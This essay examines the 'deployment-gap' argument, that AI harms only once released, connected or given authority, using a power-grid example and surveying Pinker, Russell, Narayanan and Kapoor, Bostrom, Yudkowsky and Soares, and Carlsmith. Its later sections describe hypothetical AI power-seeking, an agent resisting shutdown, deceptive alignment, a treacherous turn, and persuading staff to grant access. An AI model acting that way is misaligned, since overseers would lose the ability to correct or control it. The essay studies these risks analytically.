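# Does an AI have to be deployed and given control before it can do harm? The deployment-gap argument

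## The steps from a trained model to control over things

People who make the deployment-gap argument about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say that a newly built model harms nobody just by existing. They argue that it can do harm only once it has control over something in the real world, and that the steps between building it and its having that control give people time and places to intervene. Most authors make this argument without naming it, so the name is used here for convenience.

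The argument concerns two kinds of harm: misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. Loss of control has no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that some definitions require control to be lost permanently, while others allow that people could regain it.

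The argument also depends on distinguishing capability from power. Capability is what a model can do when someone uses it. Power is the ability to change one's environment, which requires resources, access and authority as well as capability. For example, a model might be able to plan a city-wide blackout but have no access to the electrical grid's controls.

In late 2026 the most capable AI systems can write and run software and carry out long tasks using other programs as tools, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Institutions that run physical equipment use AI more narrowly. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that American electric utilities use it to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, and that outputs that are uneven or that nobody can audit hold back wider use.

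### One model on its way to the control room

Suppose a language model comes to help run a power grid. Dispatchers, who run the grid from minute to minute, order lines and equipment in and out of service, and a bad order can cut off customers or overload another line. At first the model only advises a dispatcher. Later it drafts switching orders for the dispatcher to approve, and eventually it issues the orders itself.

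**Training.** The developer, usually a private company, decides to train the model. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the model. The weights do nothing while stored on a disk, but anyone with a copy can run the model, so a thief who took them could skip every decision described below. Some models also have contact with the outside world during training, because developers have them practise tasks with tools.

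**Testing.** The developer's staff, sometimes with outside specialists, set the model tasks to learn what it can do and how it fails. The model's access to other systems depends on the test. An exam on electrical engineering requires no access, while a test of switching skill requires at least a simulated grid. Whether the model can reach a real grid depends on how well the testers have separated it from the simulation.

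**Internal use.** The developer may use the model internally before anyone outside the company sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects the few public examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and it finished its speech model Voice Engine in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. The company alone decides what such a system can access, and the paper found no external oversight of those decisions. The model may be connected to the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of the next model, though not to a power grid. The paper sorts the possible permissions into reading resources, writing new ones (code, for instance) and executing actions. Internal versions can also lack the safeguards of the public product, since some researchers work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every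 request. Much of this is conjecture, as the paper acknowledges, because companies publish so little about their internal use.

**Public release.** Next the developer makes the model available to outsiders. It can sell access while keeping the weights on its own machines, and can then still cut a customer off. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone may download and run, but it cannot recall the copies. After release, users largely decide what the model can access.

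**Building into products.** A grid operator will rarely use a raw model. Someone has to turn it into a tool for the control room, and whoever does so decides what happens to its outputs. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) describes how a model can draft plans for operators. Utilities sometimes cut power to certain lines to keep them from starting wildfires, and operators must then work out quickly whether opening a few more lines would reduce the loss of supply. Chehade and Zhu further trained a small general-purpose OpenAI model on solved examples and had it write its plan as a short list in a fixed format. Software then checked that the list was well formed, that the lines were available and that the plan opened no more than three of them. In the version that samples several plans and picks the best, if none passes,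 the system uses a safe default, such as doing nothing.

They tested this only on a simulated grid with 118 connection points. With plans from the model before the extra training, a detailed simulation of the grid failed to find a solution in half of the scenarios. The extra training cut the failure rate to single digits, but the simulation failed least often with plans from a far simpler neural network. They call their model a "candidate generator rather than an unverified controller". The difference is entirely in the software around the model. If that software sent the model's list straight to the switches without checks, the same weights would be running the simulated grid.

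**Adoption.** An organisation must then decide to use the product, which is a slow process in a control room. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, has been testing a language model on requests for planned maintenance. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who work for the operator, write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the hoped-for gains depend on the prototype meeting performance targets. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the pilot began with several months of listening sessions and that the vendor met more than 200 of the operator's staff.

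The utility decides at this step, within reliability standards that apply whether or not it uses AI. As of August 2026, no American state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI for utility operations, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power sector, announced a shared framework for judging whether an AI system is ready for use in a utility, with levels of autonomy and tiers of use. Such a framework could serve as a gate, a condition that a model must meet before it moves to the next step.

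**Delegation.** In the last step, people give the model authority to decide or act on something that matters, with less human review than before. Adopting a model does not determine how much authority it gets, and people can expand that authority for years afterwards without installing anything new.

Two Chinese cities show what the advising and drafting stages look like in practice, though the performance figures come from the utilities themselves. In Hangzhou, a dispatcher types in a problem, such as a substation close to overload, and an AI system returns a map of the load and a plan for rerouting power. Dispatchers base their orders on that plan. *Hangzhou gets an AI dispatcher* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports one dispatcher as saying that this saves at least half an hour compared with working it out by hand. A person still gives the order, but how much that person decides depends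 on how often they have the time and the grounds to reject the plan.

In Shenzhen, a model called Lingxi filters alarms before they reach the power grid's dispatchers. *China's first megacity grid-dispatch model completes a year in Shenzhen* (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026) reports that it has cut the signals a dispatcher watches from about 750 a day to fewer than 50. It also reviews a switching ticket, the written sequence of operations for a job, in a little over ten seconds, where a dispatcher needed about half an hour. Neither task involves issuing orders, but filtering alarms gives the model a kind of authority, because dispatchers can't act on alarms they don't see. This year the utility also brought the model into the grid's "self-healing" process, which restores supply after a fault in an average of a minute and a half. Grids had automatic restoration long before language models,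 so we can't tell from that figure alone how much the model decides.

People in the Chinese energy industry expect the rule "AI assists, people decide" to hold for a long time, according to *Economic Information Daily* (2026), in *"AI dispatchers" arrive for the summer peak*. However, Zhu Hanbin (2026), in *New study proposes a framework for grid dispatch by AI agents*, describes a three-stage plan for going beyond that rule, from a team at South China University of Technology. Specialised assistants would first take on the most demanding mental tasks, such as analysing accidents, and then spread across the control room's desks. In the final stage, a hierarchy of AI agents would carry out dispatch from end to end under human supervision. The team would start with low-risk work and widen the agents' authority as they prove reliable.

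These steps do not always happen in order. The Hangzhou utility developed its own system, so it could use it in its control room without first releasing it to the public. A developer can connect a model to live systems during testing, and a customer can give a model authority on the day of purchase.

### Three meanings of "deployed"

Much of the disagreement over whether AI must be "deployed" to do harm arises because the word can refer to at least three different events.

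- **Released.** The developer has made the model available to people outside the company.
- **Connected.** Someone is running the model with tools or network access through which its outputs act on the world.
- **Put in charge.** Someone has delegated authority to it.

A model can be released, connected to other systems, or given authority without the other two. A chatbot that answers a power grid dispatcher's questions in a browser window has been released, but it has no connection to the grid or authority over it. A coding system used inside its developer's offices may be connected to many other systems even though it hasn't been released. And a model with no connection to the grid can be in charge of it, for practical purposes, if a tired dispatcher does whatever it suggests.

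The law does not settle what counts as deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts from the United States and the European Union and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also distinguishes deployment from diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into regular use, including the changes that people and organisations make in order to use it. A company can make a new capability available to millions of users overnight, but habits, organisations and laws take far longer to change. In that passage, "deployment" is close to release. But the same essay places the risks of AI at the point where it is "deployed", and there the word has to mean something closer to actual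 use, because otherwise slow diffusion would offer no protection.

### The argument in premises

With the terms separated, the argument runs as follows.

1. A trained model on its own changes nothing in the world.
2. To change something, it needs access to that thing and authority over it, or over people who will act on its outputs.
3. People grant this access and authority.
4. They grant it slowly, and they can refuse.
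5. Therefore people can secure safety on the path between the model and the world.

The first premise is close to a truism about stored weights. The second is nearly as safe if "authority" includes cases where a system has the technical permission to act and nobody stops it. Most of the dispute is about premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 has to mean that *only* people grant access and authority, because if a system could also get them by breaking into a network or deceiving an employee, guarding the official path would not be enough. Premise 4 claims both that the handover is slow and that people can refuse it, and either can be true without the other. A utility may take ten years to hand over its switching and never be able to refuse, if its rivals have already handed over theirs and it has let its dispatchers go. Another may be free to refuse but move so fast that nobody considers refusing.

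Even if all four premises hold, it follows only that people *can* ensure safety. Whether they do depends on who runs the gates, what the gates check, and whether they are at the steps where harm occurs.

The strong version of the claim about harm is that a model cannot do any unless it is deployed. How plausible this is depends on what "deployed" means. If it means released, a single serious accident during internal use would refute the claim. If it means connected, the claim is very hard to refute but much less reassuring, because developers connect models to things well before release. If it means put in charge, a model that did damage through an ordinary network connection, with no authority over anything, would be a counterexample.

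The weak claim is that most harm comes through deployment. A few counterexamples would not refute it, and it is enough to justify putting most safety effort into products, workplaces and rules of use. It does not justify ignoring the steps before deployment, because "most harm" is a count of past or expected cases, and a rare event before release could in principle do more harm than all of them.

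### The three positions and what divides them

Defenders of the deployment-gap argument, most prominently Narayanan and Kapoor, hold that an AI system's power is limited largely by institutions outside it, which can adapt. They also emphasize resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A second group holds that a sufficiently capable system could take access and authority that nobody gave it. A third group expects people to hand over control themselves in a series of convenient steps, without any AI having to seize it.

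The two opposing views are compatible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems either have enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control or could acquire them on their own. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push society towards this state. The grid model would fit the first case if a utility gave it control of switching, and the second if it could get into the switching system from somewhere else.

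The three camps disagree about matters that evidence can at least partly settle:

- Can a system gain access or authority beyond what people meant to give it, and how capable would it have to be?
- Can serious harm occur in testing or internal use, before any release?
- How fast do organisations adopt AI and delegate to it, and does the slowness come from deliberate caution or from friction that better products will remove?
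- Once an organisation has come to depend on a system, can it still take the authority back?
- Do existing rules apply at the steps where harm can occur?
- If a developer delays release, do people use the time to prepare?

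## The case that harm comes with deployment, not development

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, gave an early version of the deployment-gap argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He was answering people who feared that a very intelligent machine would seize power, or would wreck the world while pursuing a badly worded goal. He replied that without human cooperation, even a machine that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". To improve itself, it would need faster processors, the infrastructure that feeds them and robots to act on the physical world, and people would have to build these and hand over control.

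Pinker also called the disaster scenarios self-refuting, because they require designers clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing how it works. The scenarios also require a machine that can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request. In one of them, an AI told to keep the water behind a dam at the right level does so by flooding a town. Pinker held that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so a machine that failed at it would not be very intelligent.

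Pinker's evidence is the safety record of rich countries. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits governments and engineers, who studied accident statistics and then changed rules and designs. That is a good reason to expect people to make AI safer as they use it. But the governments and engineers learned from accidents that had already happened, which is acceptable only if no single accident is too big to recover from.

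Pinker also pointed out that the AI of 2019 could do only narrow tasks. AI has since become more general, but his argument about control doesn't depend on AI being narrow.

### Russell's answer

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, debated Pinker in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). Like Pinker, Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings, after which people would fix the problem or restrict further development. But he thought Pinker put far too much faith in testing.

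Russell's example was Intel's Pentium chip. Intel tested the chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a bug that made some answers wrong. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have found the bug. But such a proof usually covers only what happens inside the chip or program. Before giving an AI system real control, people would need to know how it will interact with the world. Russell doubted that anyone could simulate the whole world well enough to find out.

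Pinker objected that the frightening scenarios all involve a machine with one goal, whereas engineers design even a car to meet several, giving it brakes and a catalytic converter. Russell answered that however many goals a machine has, they combine into one ranking of possible futures, and that designers will always leave something out. Nobody lists the colour of the sky among human values, yet many people would be upset if a machine changed it. A powerful system will tend to push anything left off the list to an extreme if that helps it achieve the listed goals.

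Russell also gave a real example. By his account, the AI researcher Yann LeCun told him that one would have to be extremely stupid to put a wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it globally. When Russell asked about Facebook's practice of choosing posts to maximise clicks, LeCun said Facebook had dropped it years earlier because it was the wrong objective. Russell concluded that Facebook had done exactly what LeCun thought nobody would do.

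The Facebook case is evidence against Pinker's claim that people test a system properly before relying on it, but it is consistent with his view that harm comes with deployment, since an algorithm for choosing posts affects nobody until a company uses it. Facebook was also able to change the objective, though only after using it on a vast number of people. Pinker had answered Russell's doubts about testing by arguing that the complexity that makes failures hard to predict also makes superintelligence hard to build, because a machine would have to learn about the world through experiments that take time.

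### Four stages between a method and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) developed the argument much further in *AI as Normal Technology*. They rely less than Pinker on designers' good sense and more on how organisations take up new technology. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will shape what AI does, as they have with other technologies. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about what people will let AI control.

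They divide the path from an idea to its effects into four stages, which Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates with examples:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early adopters learn to use the products, for example to make simple apps.
4. Individuals, organisations and laws adapt. The example in the slides is "extreme personalization".

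Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every stage has a speed limit. Research is slowed because it needs expensive computing and because researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

Turning a capable system into a product takes time because the system may still be unreliable. The program AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because companies could not safely let unreliable cars practise on busy roads.

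Adaptation can take the longest. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from switching to electric power until they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

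On this account, a better model does not bring proportionally faster effects. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 that their disappointment was no reason to agree with their view, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree. Their position is consistent, but it means that new models can't be used to test the theory. A better test is how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks, which they call a key measure to track. Others dispute their reading of the adoption figures.

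### Safety as a brake, and the sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most damage. In earlier work, they compiled about 50 cases of machine learning being used to make decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will commit another crime or a parent will mistreat a child. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is harder to anticipate how a more complex model will behave in use.

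Their main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), sepsis causes a third of all hospital deaths in the United States. Epic, a hospital software company, built the tool and found it accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

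Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to the data. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This predicts the diagnosis very well in old records but is useless as a warning, because a doctor who has prescribed the antibiotics already suspects sepsis. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who studied the tool at the University of Michigan, also suspected that some of its data reflected what clinicians already thought.

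The case supports Russell's point that a developer's tests can miss a serious fault, but it is much weaker evidence that safety slows adoption. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the tool since 2017. The tool did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, and no formal system monitored its safety across hospitals. Scientific American also describes it as widely adopted before the critical evaluations appeared.

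Regulation also slows deployment less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest when they cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices. Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that the United States has no unified regulatory pathway for medical AI, and that the FDA lacks authority over many systems that support clinical decisions. Trials also lag behind, because a developer can update a sepsis algorithm every week, and the version being tested may no longer exist when the trial ends.

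The tool had little authority, which probably limited the damage. It raised alerts, and clinicians decided what to do about them. When it missed a case, the patient got roughly the care they would have had without the tool, unless staff had come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

The tool has also done better since. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech* describes how a team that installed Epic's warning system assigned about 600 patients over five months to standard care with or without the warnings. The system notified pharmacists, patients got antibiotics sooner, and their outcomes improved enough that the team thought it unethical to keep withholding it from anyone in the emergency department. Although this is the team's account of its own project, it fits the idea of an adaptation stage, because the team credits its success to fitting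 the tool around the staff and their procedures.

### Capability, power and two causal chains

Slow adoption is only part of the case, because a system might become dangerous even if organisations adopt it slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. They also accept the outline of the standard worry, that greater capability could give AI systems more power, which could lead to loss of control. But they think people can prevent AI systems from gaining power as they become more capable.

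Narayanan and Kapoor think effort should go into keeping capable AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They doubt that alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developers or users intend, could make a system safe once it had that power. People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human, tend to think that nobody can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power. They therefore focus on preventing a powerful system from escaping control, and hope that alignment would keep it from turning its power against people.

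Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt comes from misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, and only the person using the model knows the rest of the plan. Making the model refuse would block honest users, and a determined fraudster could split the job into innocent-looking pieces. They would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training. They expect the same kinds of defence to help against an AI system that acts against its users' intentions.

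Narayanan and Kapoor also compare future AI with people who have AI to help them, rather than picturing a superhuman mind facing unaided humans. Modern people hardly differ biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that future AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

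The prediction about persuasion matters for safety because an AI system that could persuade an employee to grant it access could get past any safeguard that relies on a person to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor set a demanding standard for proving them wrong. They were unimpressed by an experiment that tested whether AI could persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate anyway.

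Proponents of this argument say a dangerous system wouldn't be given power because organisations will not let a system make consequential decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones. For example, if someone sent a robot to buy paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

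This is a better argument than Pinker's because it relies on a series of trials with rising stakes instead of one round of testing before launch. It also partly answers Russell, since nobody has to simulate the whole world if they can watch the system at work in a small part of it.

A system might behave well while the stakes are low and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deceptive alignment and acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem and say developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and keep defences outside the system in case those methods fail. People who fear superintelligence reply that a sufficiently capable system would defeat any such check. The history of electricity can't settle this disagreement, because electrical machines don't change their behaviour when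 they are being tested.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero. Such a risk need not be small. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and astronomers settled the question with further measurements.

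### Control without approving every action

People need practical ways to control AI systems so that the systems can do useful work without gaining dangerous power. Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate pays too much attention to two extremes: leaving safety to the AI's own judgement, and having a person approve everything it does. Constant approval removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person either starts approving everything without looking or loses out to a competitor with a less careful system. They agree that having to keep a superintelligence in a box is terrifying, but they don't expect to face that problem, because they don't expect AI to be much more capable than people who use AI.

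Between the extremes they list many methods, most of which engineers already use elsewhere:

- Auditors can check a system before use and at intervals afterwards.
- Staff can monitor it and step in when it departs from expected behaviour.
- Designers can limit it to the data and tools its task requires, which security engineers call "least privilege".
- They can make its actions reversible, or have it fall back to a safe state when something goes wrong.
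- A simpler and more reliable AI system can watch over a more capable one.

Chehade and Zhu's grid planner already has a safe default of this kind. Financial markets instead use circuit breakers that halt trading. These were among the new curbs that followed the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading may have played a part.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to be instructing and supervising AI systems. They admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, which makes it harder to see what the AI is doing. But they think market forces, helped by regulation, will mostly keep companies from doing this, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using.

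Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They say it is too early to know how much Tesla's approach will hurt it. These four companies are all in one industry, where a crash is easy to see and to blame on the car. Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a counterexample. Social media companies arguably neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms, but they faced much less pressure to change because it was so hard to prove what harm the algorithms had done. Companies suffer in the market for careless use of AI only when people can trace the harm back to it.

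They also recognise that a company could be too large for market discipline to help. If one company's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, a mistake could destroy data on a catastrophic scale before the company went out of business. They therefore want policy to prevent power from becoming concentrated.

### Limits that self-improvement would not remove

An obvious challenge to this argument is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one. If this suddenly made progress much faster, people might have no time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

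In medical research, for example, whether AI can outperform human researchers depends partly on whether society allows AI systems to run large experiments on people. A system doesn't gain that permission by becoming more intelligent, and patients in a trial won't recover or fall ill any sooner because the system has redesigned itself. Tests of new economic policies face similar limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that self-improvement is close. AI already does much of the work of AI research, and they expect its share to grow gradually, without a sudden takeoff. But they don't think their argument depends on this. However fast new methods arrived, companies would still have to build products, and people would still have to learn to use them and reorganise their work.

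Still, they acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In an earlier essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), they allowed that AGI could cause sudden jumps in AI's effects, even if widespread use came more slowly, and they called for early warning systems.

This admission is hard to reconcile with the claim that the important limits are external, since self-improvement would make little difference if they all were. The likely explanation is that greater capability overcomes some external limits but not others. A more capable AI can't make a clinical trial's patients recover faster. Passwords and fraud checks are also external, but a more capable attacker gets past more of them. The argument is therefore strongest for limits that come from physical processes or from needing many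 people's agreement, and weaker for barriers that enough skill can overcome. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, treats self-improvement as a central point of disagreement, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not.

### Separating the economic argument from the safety argument

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that they are making two largely separate arguments, not a single argument that AI is safe because it spreads slowly. The economic argument is that better capabilities won't overcome the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that controlling it doesn't seem especially hard. They think a person can coherently accept either argument without the other.

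*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, reports that the journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI will affect jobs slowly but worries that it could quickly become dangerous in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. The essay's reply relies on the balance between attack and defence and on society's resilience, rather than on slow adoption, since attackers don't need to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Someone could also hold the opposite views, expecting AI to transform the economy within a few years but believing that audits, access limits and monitoring will keep it under control.

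Figures showing that companies are slow to use AI support the economic argument, but they don't show that a company could control a highly capable system or that the system would stay within the access people gave it.

The two arguments are not completely independent, though. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that safety regulation would be harder if adoption were so rapid that regulators stepped in too late. Their safety argument therefore relies on slow adoption to give regulators time to act.

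### Which premises are history and which are advice

Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Their argument contains both premises about what usually happens and premises about what people ought to do, and the two kinds need different support.

Some of these premises are generalisations from history. One draws on the decades that electricity, computers and the internet took to change the economy. Another is Pinker's point about falling accident rates, and a third is that organisations require evidence that a system works before trusting it with more. Evidence can weaken such premises, for instance if organisations began to hand consequential decisions to AI within months. Epic's sepsis tool does not fit the third well, since hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently shown that it worked.

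Other premises are recommendations. When new high-stakes uses of AI appear, Narayanan and Kapoor write, "we can and must regulate them". They also want designers to keep AI systems' access narrow and governments to prevent power from becoming concentrated. These may be excellent proposals, but they protect nobody until someone carries them out, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own historical examples show that this can take a long time. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies all competed at the expense of safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor say such races end when regulation makes companies bear the cost.

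Some of their most important sentences make a factual claim and a recommendation at once. They write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external. On letting AI run large medical experiments on people, they write, "We shouldn't and we won't." They may be right that we shouldn't, but that is no evidence that we won't. The prediction holds only if hospitals, regulators and governments keep refusing, even when a rival country or company has agreed.

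A few premises are predictions about technology that doesn't exist yet: that people can control highly capable systems without solving alignment, and that AI won't greatly outperform people who use AI. Past technologies provide little evidence about whether these predictions are right, and policy can't make them true.

If those predictions are wrong, following the advice could do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about a few companies or governments controlling powerful AI, so they favour making it widely available. They acknowledge that this could release a superintelligence nobody can control, if such a thing is possible. But they warn that concentrating control of AI to guard against one would make the more ordinary dangers worse.

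## The case that a capable system could take control nobody gave it

Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument is about power that people grant. An organisation gives an AI system access to data, then tools, and perhaps later a job to run, and the organisation can stop at any point. But people and companies also gain power that nobody grants them. A start-up earns money and hires staff, a lobbyist makes friends in government, and a burglar picks a lock. If an AI system could acquire power in similar ways, giving it only a modest job would not be enough to limit its power.

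### Why a modest goal could lead to a search for power

Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a system that makes plans and carries them out, to increase an online shop's sales. More money would let the agent buy more advertising, and more computing power would let it run more copies of itself and test more prices. It would meet less resistance if it had allies, such as suppliers who depend on the shop. It would also have a reason to stay switched on, because it couldn't increase sales if someone switched it off.

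Each of these things would help the agent reach its goal without being the goal itself, and each would help just as much if the goal were to prove theorems or cure a disease. Agents with very different goals therefore have reasons to seek the same means, which philosophers call instrumental convergence.

The agent could seek more resources and abilities through ordinary channels, such as taking on paid work, arguing for a larger budget, or writing software that widens what it can do. The shop's owner might welcome every step. A narrow role therefore need not stay narrow, because the agent may get more of its assigned work done by reaching beyond the role.

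The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win when its programmers make it better at analysing the game. If the thesis is right, designers can't count on a system to adopt human values just because it is intelligent enough to understand them. This contradicts Pinker's view that a machine too single-minded to weigh conflicting goals would not be very intelligent.

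Bostrom added two ideas that later authors still use. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else. A "treacherous turn" occurs when a deceptively aligned system that behaved well while it was weak stops behaving well.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents would tend to seek power. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, sets out five challenges to these proofs, aimed mainly at a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and another by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Without a proof, instrumental convergence supports the more modest claim that a system that plans well in pursuit of a lasting goal has a reason to seek power, though other reasons can outweigh it. For example, the shop's agent would also have a reason to stay within its budget if its owner would notice the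 overspending and switch it off.

### Would harmless tasks keep a system harmless?

A company might hope to avoid the problem by continuing to make its AI more capable but using it only for tasks that look safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to this idea in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example comes from senior people in AI, who suggested to them years ago that a very persuasive system could talk the world's politicians into banning dangerous AI development. Such a system would only have to talk, so it would not need robots or a laboratory.

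Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "just talking" takes broad skill. To change the mind of a wary politician who has heard about its powers, a system would have to predict in detail how people react and steer them towards an unlikely outcome. It would need to be able to think any thought that a person can. Because developers train such systems rather than design them part by part, they can't ensure that a system uses these abilities only on politicians. Yudkowsky and Soares write that you shouldn't be surprised if an AI trained to drive red cars very well also drives blue ones. If ordinary good arguments are enough to persuade politicians, people can make those arguments now without the AI.

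Yudkowsky and Soares treat a more restricted proposal the same way. Suppose an AI only outputs mathematical proofs, and a simple, trusted program checks them. That might well be safe, but they ask which theorem would stop the next developer from building a dangerous system. Some people answer that governments could ban every AI except the theorem provers, but then all the safety would come from the ban.

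This is a good argument against the hope that one company could use a very powerful but tightly restricted AI to protect the world from everyone else's. It is weaker against the ordinary commercial version of the proposal, because a system too weak to be dangerous might still serve a utility that wants help with switching orders well. The comparison with cars also concerns only ability, and a system that is able to do harm won't necessarily do it. To get from general ability to danger, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise, which they state as a question: how would anyone build a system with superhuman abilities that fails to notice that escaping its operators' control would serve its goals?

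### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into steps and put a probability on each. He wrote it as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. He doesn't assume a superintelligence, a sudden jump in capability or a single system that takes over the world. His subject is any system with three properties:

- It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
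- It makes and carries out plans, using a model of the world, in pursuit of objectives.
- Its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people.

He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The steps concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have come true. In May 2023, a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, gave their own figures for the same steps. Carlsmith reports them in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

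| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but which still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 25% |
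| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

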